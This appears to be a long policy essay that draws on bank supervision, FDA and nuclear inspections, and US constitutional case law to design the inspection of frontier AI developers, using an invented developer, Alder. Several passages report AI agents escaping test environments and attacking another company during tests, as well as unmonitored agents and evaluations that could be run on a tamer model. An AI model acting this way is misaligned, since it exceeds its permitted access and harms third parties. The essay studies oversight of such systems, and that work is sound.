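The U.S. Code lets an examiner make a "thorough examination of all the affairs" of a national bank and question people under oath. The same power covers the bank's affiliates, which are companies under common ownership. The Code also lets the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, publish the examination report if a bank has not followed his recommendations within 120 days, after giving the bank 90 days' notice.

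Bank supervisors once had few options between privately warning a bank and closing it. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, describes how Congress filled that gap. Since 1966, the banking agencies have been able to remove a bank's officials and order it to stop an unsafe practice, and in 1978 Congress added fines. Supervisors also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, usually once a year. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can require it to seek approval for new directors. Supervisors can also delay a merger, which gives a bank that wants to buy a competitor a strong reason to address their concerns.

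Banks need supervisors as well as rules because nobody can directly measure the chance that a bank will fail. Regulators instead set requirements for things they can measure, such as capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), and banks then adapt to those requirements. Tarullo gives the example of an international rule that required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, which led banks to offer many lines that lasted just under a year. An AI developer could similarly keep a model just below a compute threshold, and an examiner who could read its training plans would be more likely to notice.

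### Subsidiaries with their own regulators

In 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act let banks, securities firms and insurers combine under one parent company. The Federal Reserve supervised the parent, but Congress did not want it to duplicate the work of the Securities and Exchange Commission or state insurance regulators. The U.S. Code's *12 USC 1831v* lists the resulting limits on the Federal Reserve's power to demand reports from the securities and insurance subsidiaries, examine them and set their capital requirements.

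The Federal Reserve had to accept existing reports as far as possible. It could examine a subsidiary that was a broker or insurer only if it had reasonable cause to believe that the subsidiary endangered an affiliated bank or was breaking a law the Federal Reserve enforced, or if it concluded from the reports that only an examination would let it understand the subsidiary's risk controls.

Congress replaced these limits in 2010, after a financial crisis in which much of the risk had built up outside ordinary banks. Under the current U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve can examine a subsidiary for risks to the stability of the financial system. It must still rely on other regulators' examinations as far as possible and consult them before starting its own. It is unclear how much the 1999 limits contributed to the crisis. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, two of the investment banks that collapsed,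 did not belong to bank holding companies, so the Federal Reserve did not supervise them.

A conglomerate such as SpaceX would raise the same question for an AI regulator. Suppose its AI agents could change settings in the satellite network. A rule like the one from 1999 would require the regulator to have some evidence of danger before examining the network, but the regulator might not be able to get that evidence without an examination. A rule like the current one would let it examine the agents' connection to the network because of the risk, after consulting the agencies that already regulate satellites.

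### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. According to Tarullo, federal insurance did not cover 94% of its deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut the bonds' value by about 6%.

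Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank's bonds lost value. The rules for banks of its size did not require it to subtract those losses from its capital unless it sold the bonds. At the end of the year it reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

Supervisors had noticed part of the problem. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review says examiners found weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they finished. When SVB's risk models gave unfavorable results, the bank changed the models' assumptions.

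A new supervisory team took over in 2021, once SVB was large enough for closer oversight. The Federal Reserve reports that the team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient that autumn. Officials decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Supervisors lowered the rating in August 2022, then began drafting an agreement for the bank to fix its problems. Several offices had to review the agreement, and it was still a draft when SVB failed almost seven months after the downgrade.

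On 1 December 2022 the team warned senior officials that SVB's greatest weakness in a recession would be its ability to pay depositors. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day.

The supervisors had all the access they needed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and collect more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. Supervisors were also short-staffed. Banking assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%. Tarullo notes that the Federal Reserve has since announced a further 30% cut.

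Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, offered a different explanation in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about compliance processes rather than the risks that destroyed SVB. The list of findings partly supports him. Of the 31 findings still open when the bank failed, one concerned interest rate risk, six liquidity, and about a dozen technology and data security. But Newell's account does not explain why supervisors took so long to act on the risks they identified.

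The review has its own limits. Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised SVB wrote it in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they benefited from hindsight. Successful interventions also rarely become public, because supervisors normally keep their work confidential. Tarullo thinks the wider research suggests that supervision has made banks safer overall, but he doubts that it works well enough to prevent periodic large failures.

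The Swiss banking supervisor also hesitated with Credit Suisse. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the supervisor had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

An examiner at Alder, the invented developer, might likewise discover in January that nobody monitors some of the agents running Model C, and still be collecting evidence in June. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so an outside team as slow as SVB's examiners would not have prevented it. A law could set a deadline by which an examiner must either close a serious finding or escalate it, so that someone would have to sign off on any delay.

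### Taking over a failing bank

California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March 2023 and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. A receiver takes over the powers of a bank's shareholders, directors and managers. The FDIC moved SVB's business into a temporary bank and, a little over two weeks later, sold most of that business to another bank, First Citizens.

Few public bodies have a stronger right over a private company than bank supervisors, who can put a bank into receivership, and Congress has tried to make them use that power in time. A 1991 law requires them to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Once capital falls to 2% of the bank's assets, they normally have 90 days to put it into receivership or a similar process. Silicon Valley Bank never met this trigger before its run, because its reported capital stayed well above the minimum.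 If a law let officials take over an AI developer when its safety tests went badly, and the developer ran the tests, that trigger could fail in the same way, because the reported results might not show the problem.

A receiver for Alder would also have a harder job than the FDIC. Thousands of American banks know how to look after deposits, and a fund that banks pay into covers the FDIC's losses. Only a few companies could run Model C safely, and most of them compete with Alder. The receiver would need a lot of cash immediately to pay for computing. Until it found a buyer, its most useful work might be to keep the security staff employed and the weights secure.

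### The records a drug inspector cannot read

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories under section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. An inspector who presents credentials and a written notice may enter at reasonable times and examine the equipment, materials, containers and labels. In a factory that makes medicines, the inspector may also examine records, processes and controls that bear on whether the products break the law. Congress excluded five kinds of data from these inspections, with exceptions for some of them.

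| Data that section 704 excludes | What the inspector can still see | A similar rule at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | No exception | Closes Alder's profits and fundraising |
| Sales | Shipment data | Closes customer contracts, but leaves open a list of everyone who has received model weights |
| Pricing | No exception | Closes prices and discounts |
| Personnel | Qualifications of technical and professional staff who do regulated work | Closes pay and appraisals, but leaves open the training of staff who oversee agents |
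| Research | Data on new drugs, medical devices and some other products that the FDA's reporting and inspection rules cover | Closes early ideas, but leaves open experiments on models above a set capability |

The exceptions follow from the law's purpose. An inspector who finds a contaminated batch has to know where the factory sent it, but not what the customer paid. Both sides also know in advance from the list which files are closed, so they have less to argue about during an inspection. A company that refuses a lawful inspection commits an offence. Since 2012, it has also been illegal to sell a drug whose maker delays or limits an inspection, because the drug counts as adulterated.

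Food inspectors had weaker access to records, with serious results. In 2008 and 2009 a salmonella outbreak traced to the Peanut Corporation of America killed nine people and made more than 700 ill. Georgia officials had inspected the company's plant on the FDA's behalf but had not seen its internal laboratory results, some of which were positive for salmonella. The FDA obtained those results in January 2009 under a bioterrorism law that lets it demand food records when there is a serious threat to health. In 2011 Congress widened the FDA's access to records and required most food factories to write safety plans that inspectors can read.

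American states now get AI developers' summaries of their test results but not the data, much as Georgia did with the peanut company. Section 704 suggests that a law can protect a great deal of commercial information and still let inspectors see test results. Two of its exclusions would need wider exceptions in AI. A broad exclusion for financial data might hide the chip invoices that an auditor needs to detect a secret training run. The exception for research data matters even more, because a drug in early research is usually harmless to people outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's research prototype attacked another company.

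### Inspecting only what a country declares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its oldest type of agreement, called item-specific, covers only named material, equipment or facilities, often because the country that supplied them insisted on it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, have agreements of this type. A government can comply with such an agreement at one reactor while making bombs with material from another. Similarly, a regulator with rights over only one of a developer's AI models might never see the others.

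Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive agreement, which covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each government declares what it has. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the government's accounts. They aim to notice quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. In routine inspections, they can go only to agreed points in declared facilities.

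Iraq had a comprehensive agreement. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in order. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a weapon. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme, including a plant at Tarmiya that used electromagnets to enrich uranium. Iraq's accounts of its declared material had balanced because it kept the secret work separate from that material.

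Comprehensive agreements already let the IAEA ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had not used that right to look for hidden sites until 1993, when it asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea. It asked partly because samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused, and the agency could do little more than report it to the Security Council.

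The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, was written to fix the weakness that Iraq exposed. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 countries have it in force. Iran began applying it in 2016 and stopped in 2021.

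The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to declare every large training run, every data centre used for one and every internal model above a set capability, and to let inspectors visit sites where a declaration seemed incomplete. An inspector at Alder could then ask why a group of chips had used so much electricity in a month when Alder reported no training.

### Managed access

Wider inspections expose more secrets, so the Additional Protocol allows "managed access". A country can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, maintain safety or withhold information that would help someone build a weapon. It might cover equipment with a cloth, switch off screens or lead inspectors along a fixed route. But these arrangements must not stop inspectors from establishing that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If inspectors would need to see a covered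 machine to establish this, the country has to offer them another way to do it.

Brazil reached a similar compromise in 2004, though it had not accepted the protocol. It did not want inspectors to see the centrifuges that enrich uranium at its plant in Resende. After months of negotiation, the IAEA agreed to leave the centrifuges covered and check the pipes and valves around them. The inspectors could still measure what went in and came out.

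Managed access could work well for model weights. An evaluator who wants to know whether Model C can plan a cyberattack needs to run it, but doesn't need a copy. Alder could supply a locked room with a computer that runs the evaluator's tests and releases only the results. The evaluator would need to confirm that the computer was running Model C and not a tamer version, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights with that of the model Alder's engineers use every day.

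### Inspectors who stay on site

American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally posts at least two at each plant and moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The inspectors can walk around the plant freely, watch repairs and attend meetings, but the company runs the reactor.

Resident inspectors do not catch everything. In 2001 the commission worried that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio might have cracks around the tubes in their lids. Its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and they compromised on mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's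 high-pressure water. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had agreed to wait largely to limit the owner's costs. As at SVB, the regulator had people on site, a specific concern and the legal power to act.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners stationed at a fictional developer, on the model of the Federal Reserve's teams at large banks. Because they are there every day, they notice when the time spent on an evaluation drops from six weeks to two. They also independently estimate how much research the company has automated, and officials compare those estimates with the company's quarterly reports. When government testers find that a new model has crossed a danger threshold, the company has seven days to respond. Internal use stops in the meantime because the company's own safety plan requires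 it. The story's easy ending is invented, so it explains the proposal but gives no evidence that it would work.

Examiners can be based outside the company. Britain's bank supervisors do most of their work from their own offices, because bank records are easy to send. Most AI records are too, and an inspector could visit for the few tasks that require direct access to weights. Continuous attention probably matters more than a permanent office on site. A yearly inspection suits a factory whose process rarely changes, but a developer can give its agents new permissions in an afternoon.

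A standing team is affordable when there are few companies to watch. Placing twelve examiners at each of five leading developers would take 60 people. At $1 million each, the salary Thomas suggests for a good AI engineer, they would cost $60 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on computing in two days.

### Applying supervision to AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to use it. He proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, then request documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might do little more than share good safety practices between developers. If they found serious dangers, they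 could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Supervision is attractive because government could learn a great deal before writing detailed rules. Wills points out that supervisors could also monitor a developer's internal use of its AI and discover abilities it had not announced. A supervisor at OpenAI might have heard about the escaping agents in May, but would have needed to understand their importance better than OpenAI's managers did.

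Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision should be used only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of official discretion, and supervision can achieve it. The paper concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The first condition has become easier to defend since the Hugging Face attack, which California's disclosure law did not require OpenAI to report. The second is harder to judge after 2026. A federal court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, and an official with broad discretion over releases could do the same less visibly. The third depends on whether government can hire people who understand the models. Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract some of them despite lower pay.

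Supervisors, like embedded evaluators, may also become too friendly with the companies they watch. To counter this, bank regulators move examiners to different banks every few years, make them wait before they join a bank they supervised, and have one team study the same issue at many banks. The last remedy would suit AI particularly well, because a team that compared how five developers monitor their agents would soon notice if one left its cybersecurity tests unmonitored.

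Wills wants supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. He warns that their scope tends to grow, which adds to companies' costs and takes attention away from the worst dangers. The long list of supervisory findings at SVB suggests that scope can grow even without a change in the law. An examiner with access to everything can always find something to write up, and it is easier to prove that a document is missing than that a strategy is dangerous.

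Tarullo thinks that AI may eventually be the best remedy, because it could read far more of a bank's records than examiners can. AI could do the same with a developer's records, but the supervisor might have to use a model made by one of the developer's competitors or by the developer itself, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

### Copies and unsettled standards

Nuclear inspectors can detect theft by measuring uranium, because if someone steals 10 kilograms, the accounts no longer balance. A thief who copies Alder's Model C leaves the original in place, so counting models would not reveal the theft. Inspectors would have to check who can access the weights and whether large amounts of data have left the building. Counting chips, which are physical objects, would help them find secret training runs but not stolen models.

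Copying also weakens the remedies that other inspectors rely on. The FDA can have a company recall a bad batch, and the FDIC can take control of a failed bank's accounts. Neither remedy would work on weights that people have already downloaded. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the supervisor of such a model would have no single company to watch. Inspectors therefore have to catch most problems before a model's weights are released or stolen.

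An opinion article in Fortune (2026) rejects the nuclear comparison for another reason. It argues that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world. It suggests a better model is the international rules against money laundering, which combine common standards with expert reviews and consequences for those that break them. The objection is weaker for training than for use, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, while a finished model can run in many ordinary ones.

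The lack of agreed safety standards for frontier AI is a problem for all of these inspection models. A drug inspector can compare a tablet with its approved formula, and a nuclear inspector looks for a known number of kilograms of material. Banking's standard is less definite. Tarullo observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Capital rules now supply much of the answer, and he thinks supervisors should mainly stop banks from undermining those rules and should not quietly make them stricter. Where no rule exists, supervisors have to balance lending against safety themselves.

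AI supervisors would be in that position almost everywhere. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may try to escape its test environment before it is too dangerous to use inside the company. Wills treats such uncertainty as a reason for flexible supervision, because a rigid rule might soon be wrong. But the uncertainty also makes a supervisor's decision harder to challenge. If an examiner ordered Alder to stop using Model C after two escapes in 10,000 tests, Alder could not point to a standard it had met, and a judge would have none to apply. Examiners can read logs or repeat tests without a settled standard, but an order to stop should at least rest on a threshold that the supervisor had published beforehand or that Alder had set for itself.

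## What limits does the US Constitution set?

A law that gives inspectors or evaluators access to an American AI developer has to comply with the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Fifth and Fourteenth also require fair procedure before the government deprives anyone of property. Companies have these rights too. Legal scholars have applied the property rules to AI disclosure laws, but the leading cases on inspections concern a plumbing firm, a junkyard, hotels and farms, so applying them to an AI developer is an inference.

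### When inspectors need a warrant

In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector visited Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical company in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company; it had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant, and the inspector had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that Barlow could refuse to let the inspector in without a warrant.

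Inspectors can get such a warrant fairly easily, without evidence that the company has broken the law. They can instead show a judge that a neutral plan selected it for inspection. In 1983, for example, an inspector seeking to visit an Alabama steel plant gave a magistrate the agency's inspection plan and an affidavit explaining how the plan had selected that plant. The magistrate found this sufficient, according to a Justice Department brief. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

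A similar plan for AI might schedule a visit every quarter to each developer above a spending threshold, with an extra visit after a serious incident. To approve a visit to Alder, the invented developer, a judge would only have to check that the visit followed the plan. The plan would also make it harder for an official who wanted to punish Alder for its opinions to justify an unscheduled search.

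In *Barlow's*, the Court rejected the government's claim that its inspectors could read, without a warrant, any records directly related to an inspection. The ruling matters more for an AI developer than for a plumbing company because most of the evidence at a developer is in logs, messages and test results.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

Some businesses are so closely regulated that their owners should expect inspectors to arrive without a warrant. In 1982 five police officers inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a New York law on businesses that take cars apart. They asked for his licence and his record of vehicles, and he had neither. They then checked the identification numbers on his stock and found stolen cars and parts.

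The Supreme Court upheld the inspection in *New York v. Burger* (1987) and set three conditions for warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation. And the statute must substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. New York's law limited discretion enough because it allowed inspections only during business hours and only of certain records, vehicles and parts.

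*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow the exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to keep information about their guests for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the requirement to show police the records, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. Google, whose parent company also owns Google DeepMind, filed a brief supporting the hotels.

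### Would frontier AI qualify?

A new industry can count as closely regulated. When the Supreme Court approved warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it observed that a test based only on age would exclude dangerous new industries such as nuclear power. A government lawyer could make the same argument about frontier AI.

The lawyer could also compare Alder to Burger's junkyard. New York made Burger register, pay a fee and keep records, and from January it will make large AI developers register, pay part of the regulator's costs and publish safety frameworks. But no state AI law lets officials enter a developer's premises, so Alder has had little reason to expect inspections. The Court in *Patel* also gave no weight to rules like those that apply to many other businesses. Congress would therefore probably need to write detailed rules on things like security and monitoring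 before it could call the industry closely regulated.

The government's better argument is that frontier models are dangerous. The Court distinguished hotels from mines because hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous", even though criminals can use them. Alder might claim that its models are like hotel rooms, harmless until a customer misuses them. The Hugging Face attack weakens that claim, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company during OpenAI's own tests, without any customer misusing them.

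Lower courts disagree about how far the exception extends. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that gave a kennel owner 30 minutes to make his premises available once an inspector arrived. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated and, if so, whether the inspections were reasonable. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights, reports that another court rejected cannabis inspections because officers had too much discretion. In July, in *Wheely USA v. New York*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the federal appeals court in New York to reject a broad reading of the exception.

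Even if frontier AI qualified, the government would have to show why it could not get a warrant. Los Angeles argued that hotels would falsify their records if they had time to object. The Court replied that police could get a warrant without notice, or guard the records until a hearing. An AI agency could ask a judge to order Alder to preserve its logs. A surprise check of live systems has a stronger justification, since Alder could change its agents' permissions in minutes, but a judge could approve the check in advance too. Congress would lose little by requiring a warrant whenever a developer refuses entry, except in an emergency. The law would not have to depend on an uncertain exception.

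### What the statute should say

The table compares vague wording with wording that should be easier to defend. A "covered model" here means one above a set capability level, whether or not the developer has released it.

| Subject | Vague wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At any time | In working hours, once a quarter, and within 72 hours of a serious incident |
| Place | Any company premises | Sites where staff train, store or run covered models, and systems those models can reach |
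| Scope | Any useful records | Activity logs, safety tests, access permissions and security records for covered models |
| Choice of developer | Any developer the agency selects | Every developer above the threshold, on a published schedule |
| Refusal | An immediate fine | A fine only after a neutral official has rejected the developer's objection |

An agency can usually demand documents with an administrative subpoena, which the company can challenge before it faces a penalty. The agency does not need to suspect a violation. By 2002 federal agencies had about 335 separate powers to issue these subpoenas, according to a government report that the Court cited in *Patel*. A developer can still delay by sending very little, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. The agency then has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

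The Fourth Amendment does not by itself limit an inspector to the statute's purpose. Burger's inspectors were police officers, and the Court let the state prosecute him for the stolen property they found. If an AI inspector found evidence of tax fraud while properly reading Alder's chip invoices, the government could probably use it. A legislature that wants the inspector to pursue only catastrophic risks has to write that limit into the statute.

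The same rules might apply to a private evaluator whom the law forces a developer to admit. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal regulations, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests. By analogy, Congress could not avoid the Fourth Amendment just by sending a private firm. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer that refused its verifier access, so the bill should let the developer contest a demand before any fine starts accumulating.

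### Trade secrets given to the government

Inspectors who enter lawfully may still learn valuable secrets. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to get permission to sell pesticides, and the agency could use that data when it considered competitors' products.

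The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto handed over the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed secrecy, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the statute specified how the agency might use and disclose companies' data, and a company that then applied for a permit accepted those terms.

An AI law should therefore specify from the start who may see a developer's submissions. Under New York's act, the new office may share developers' reports with other government bodies, so Alder would struggle to claim later that it expected only that office to read them.

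Publication is riskier for the government, since a trade secret loses its legal protection once competitors can read it. AI companies are especially likely to sue because trade secrecy is often their only protection (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). Copyright probably does not protect model weights, because a mathematical process produces them, and patents cover only some AI inventions.

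Suppose a law made Alder publish a training method that gave it a $1 billion advantage over competitors. A court might order the government to pay for the loss. If the same law let a few evaluators study the method under a duty of secrecy, Alder would keep nearly all of that advantage.

Courts have seldom decided such cases. Musser found only one, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The Massachusetts statute required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. Two of the three federal appeals judges ruled for the companies, but for different reasons. One thought publication would destroy the whole value of the secret. The other weighed the economic loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, which is the usual test when a regulation reduces the value of property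 without eliminating it.

xAI has made the same kind of claim against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law. The judge accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI argued its appeal on 18 November and that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

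In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a summary would reveal much, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs. Hattingh expects the frontier safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, to be easier to defend, because they aim to prevent mass deaths and exempt trade secrets from publication. But according to an article in Lawfare, that exemption may strengthen companies' expectation of secrecy, and so their case against any stricter law that follows.

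Musser suggests that legislators let companies claim compensation through arbitration. A court would then be less likely to strike down the whole statute, though the government might have to pay some claims. The pesticide law had such a procedure, but the Massachusetts tobacco law did not. Musser adds that the government can sometimes take property without compensation in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. Either principle might help defend an AI safety law, but courts would have to extend it to trade secrets about models.

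### Evaluators on the premises

Putting evaluators inside a company raises another property question, because owners normally decide who may enter. A California regulation let union organisers visit farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was a taking. Part-year access still counted because the majority saw no reason to treat access on 364 days differently from access on 365 (quoted in California Globe).

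On its own, that ruling would threaten any law that gave evaluators desks at Alder all year, but Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished the organisers from health and safety inspectors. Fruit Growers News' *Victory for property rights seen in Supreme Court union trespassing case* (2021) quotes him explaining that the organisers' visits had no connection to a benefit the farms received or a risk they posed to the public. Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access* notes that Roberts also said the government may require inspections as a condition of permits and licences. Roberts's examples included inspections of drug factories and nuclear material.

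A law on AI evaluators would probably fit this exception if it tied their access to registration or a licence, if their work concerned the dangers that justified the licence, and if the access was roughly proportionate to those dangers. Evaluators could test how Alder monitors Model C, but a right to attend every company meeting would be harder to defend. Illinois's audit looks fairly safe on this reasoning, because the developer chooses the auditor, who checks compliance with a safety law.

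Alder might reply that permission to run its own business is not a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not demand part of farmers' raisin crop in return for letting them sell the rest. The Court contrasted raisins with the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or pesticides, and evidence that models can help make weapons or break into computer systems would support the comparison to pesticides.

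*Cedar Point* concerns people who physically enter private property. If a rule instead let evaluators log in remotely, courts would probably apply the looser test for regulations that reduce a property's value. Legislators therefore have a small reason under the Takings Clause to prefer remote access, even though an office at the developer's site is probably more secure. A well-drafted licence condition should make such an office possible.

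### Notice, reasons and a hearing

An order to stop using a model takes more from a developer than an inspection does. Before the government deprives a company of property, due process usually requires it to give notice, explain its reasons and let the company respond to an impartial decision-maker. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that courts should decide what procedure a case requires by weighing what the owner stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government.

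*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on model licensing and the classification of AI research, argues that the government must define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. If officials have wide discretion over new licences, an applicant may have no legal interest for due process to protect. A developer that already holds a licence has much more to lose. Alder would own the weights of Model C in either case, but it needs to know whether its right to use or release the model begins when training starts, when the model passes a test or when Alder receives a licence.

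In an emergency, the government can issue an order before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld this power for coal mines. Inspectors could stop work immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The mine's owner could then ask for temporary relief, and officials had to grant or refuse it within five days. If Alder's agents were attacking a hospital's computers, the government could presumably order Alder to stop them at once. The government would have a weaker case for acting before a hearing if it had known about the danger for weeks.

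The owner may sometimes have to wait longer than five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed regulators to suspend a bank's president before a hearing, even though a decision could take 90 days. A grand jury, which was independent of the regulator, had already found grounds to charge him with a crime. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which could last about 45 days, would be safer from a constitutional challenge if Alder could ask a judge to lift one within the first week, or if an independent evaluator had to confirm the danger.

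National security does not remove these duties. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the government should first have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it reply. The same would apply if the government blocked Model C because of a classified cyber test. Officials could keep the test secret, but they should tell Alder as much as they safely can about what the model did. For an order like the June one against Anthropic's models, that might mean giving the developer an unclassified description of the jailbreak and an early chance to dispute it.

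### Access by contract

A developer can avoid most of these disputes by agreeing to let outsiders in. The Court in *Patel* said that police need no warrant if an owner consents, and in *Barlow's* it expected most businesses to cooperate. If a company invites evaluators in, the government has not taken its property. The Constitution also mostly restrains public bodies, so it doesn't limit what a lender can demand in a loan contract. This is one reason METR could work inside Anthropic without a new law.

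Contracts can also go further than many legislatures would. A statute that forced developers to accept the terms Anthropic agreed to with METR, including publication without prior approval, would face trade-secret and property claims under *Monsanto* and *Cedar Point*.

The Court in *Barlow's* said that employees can report what they see at work and that the government can use that information. By analogy, an invited evaluator could probably also warn officials about a dangerous model if the contract allowed it. But if officials had asked the evaluator to look for particular evidence, a court might treat the evaluator as their agent and apply the Fourth Amendment.

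Consent has to be genuine. In *License to model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer describes the federal review of new models as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A developer that agrees because it fears losing its foreign customers might later argue that it had no real choice. It would need evidence of a threat, since courts do not usually treat ordinary commercial or political pressure as coercion.

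Licence terms can raise the same problem. In the Kansas kennel case, the appeals court revived a claim that the state had unlawfully made owners give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. So although the government can attach inspections to a permit under *Cedar Point*, a court might still strike down a condition that Alder accept any search at any time. Congress should require Alder to accept scheduled inspections of specified systems, with a right to object.

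Alder also cannot consent for everyone whose information an inspector might see. Its customers' conversations may be private, and its cloud company holds other customers' data on the same premises. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing a cloud company to give the government its users' data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly when the users have encrypted it. A contract with Alder could give officials access to Alder's own logs and models, but they would need separate legal authority to see files belonging to the cloud company's other customers.
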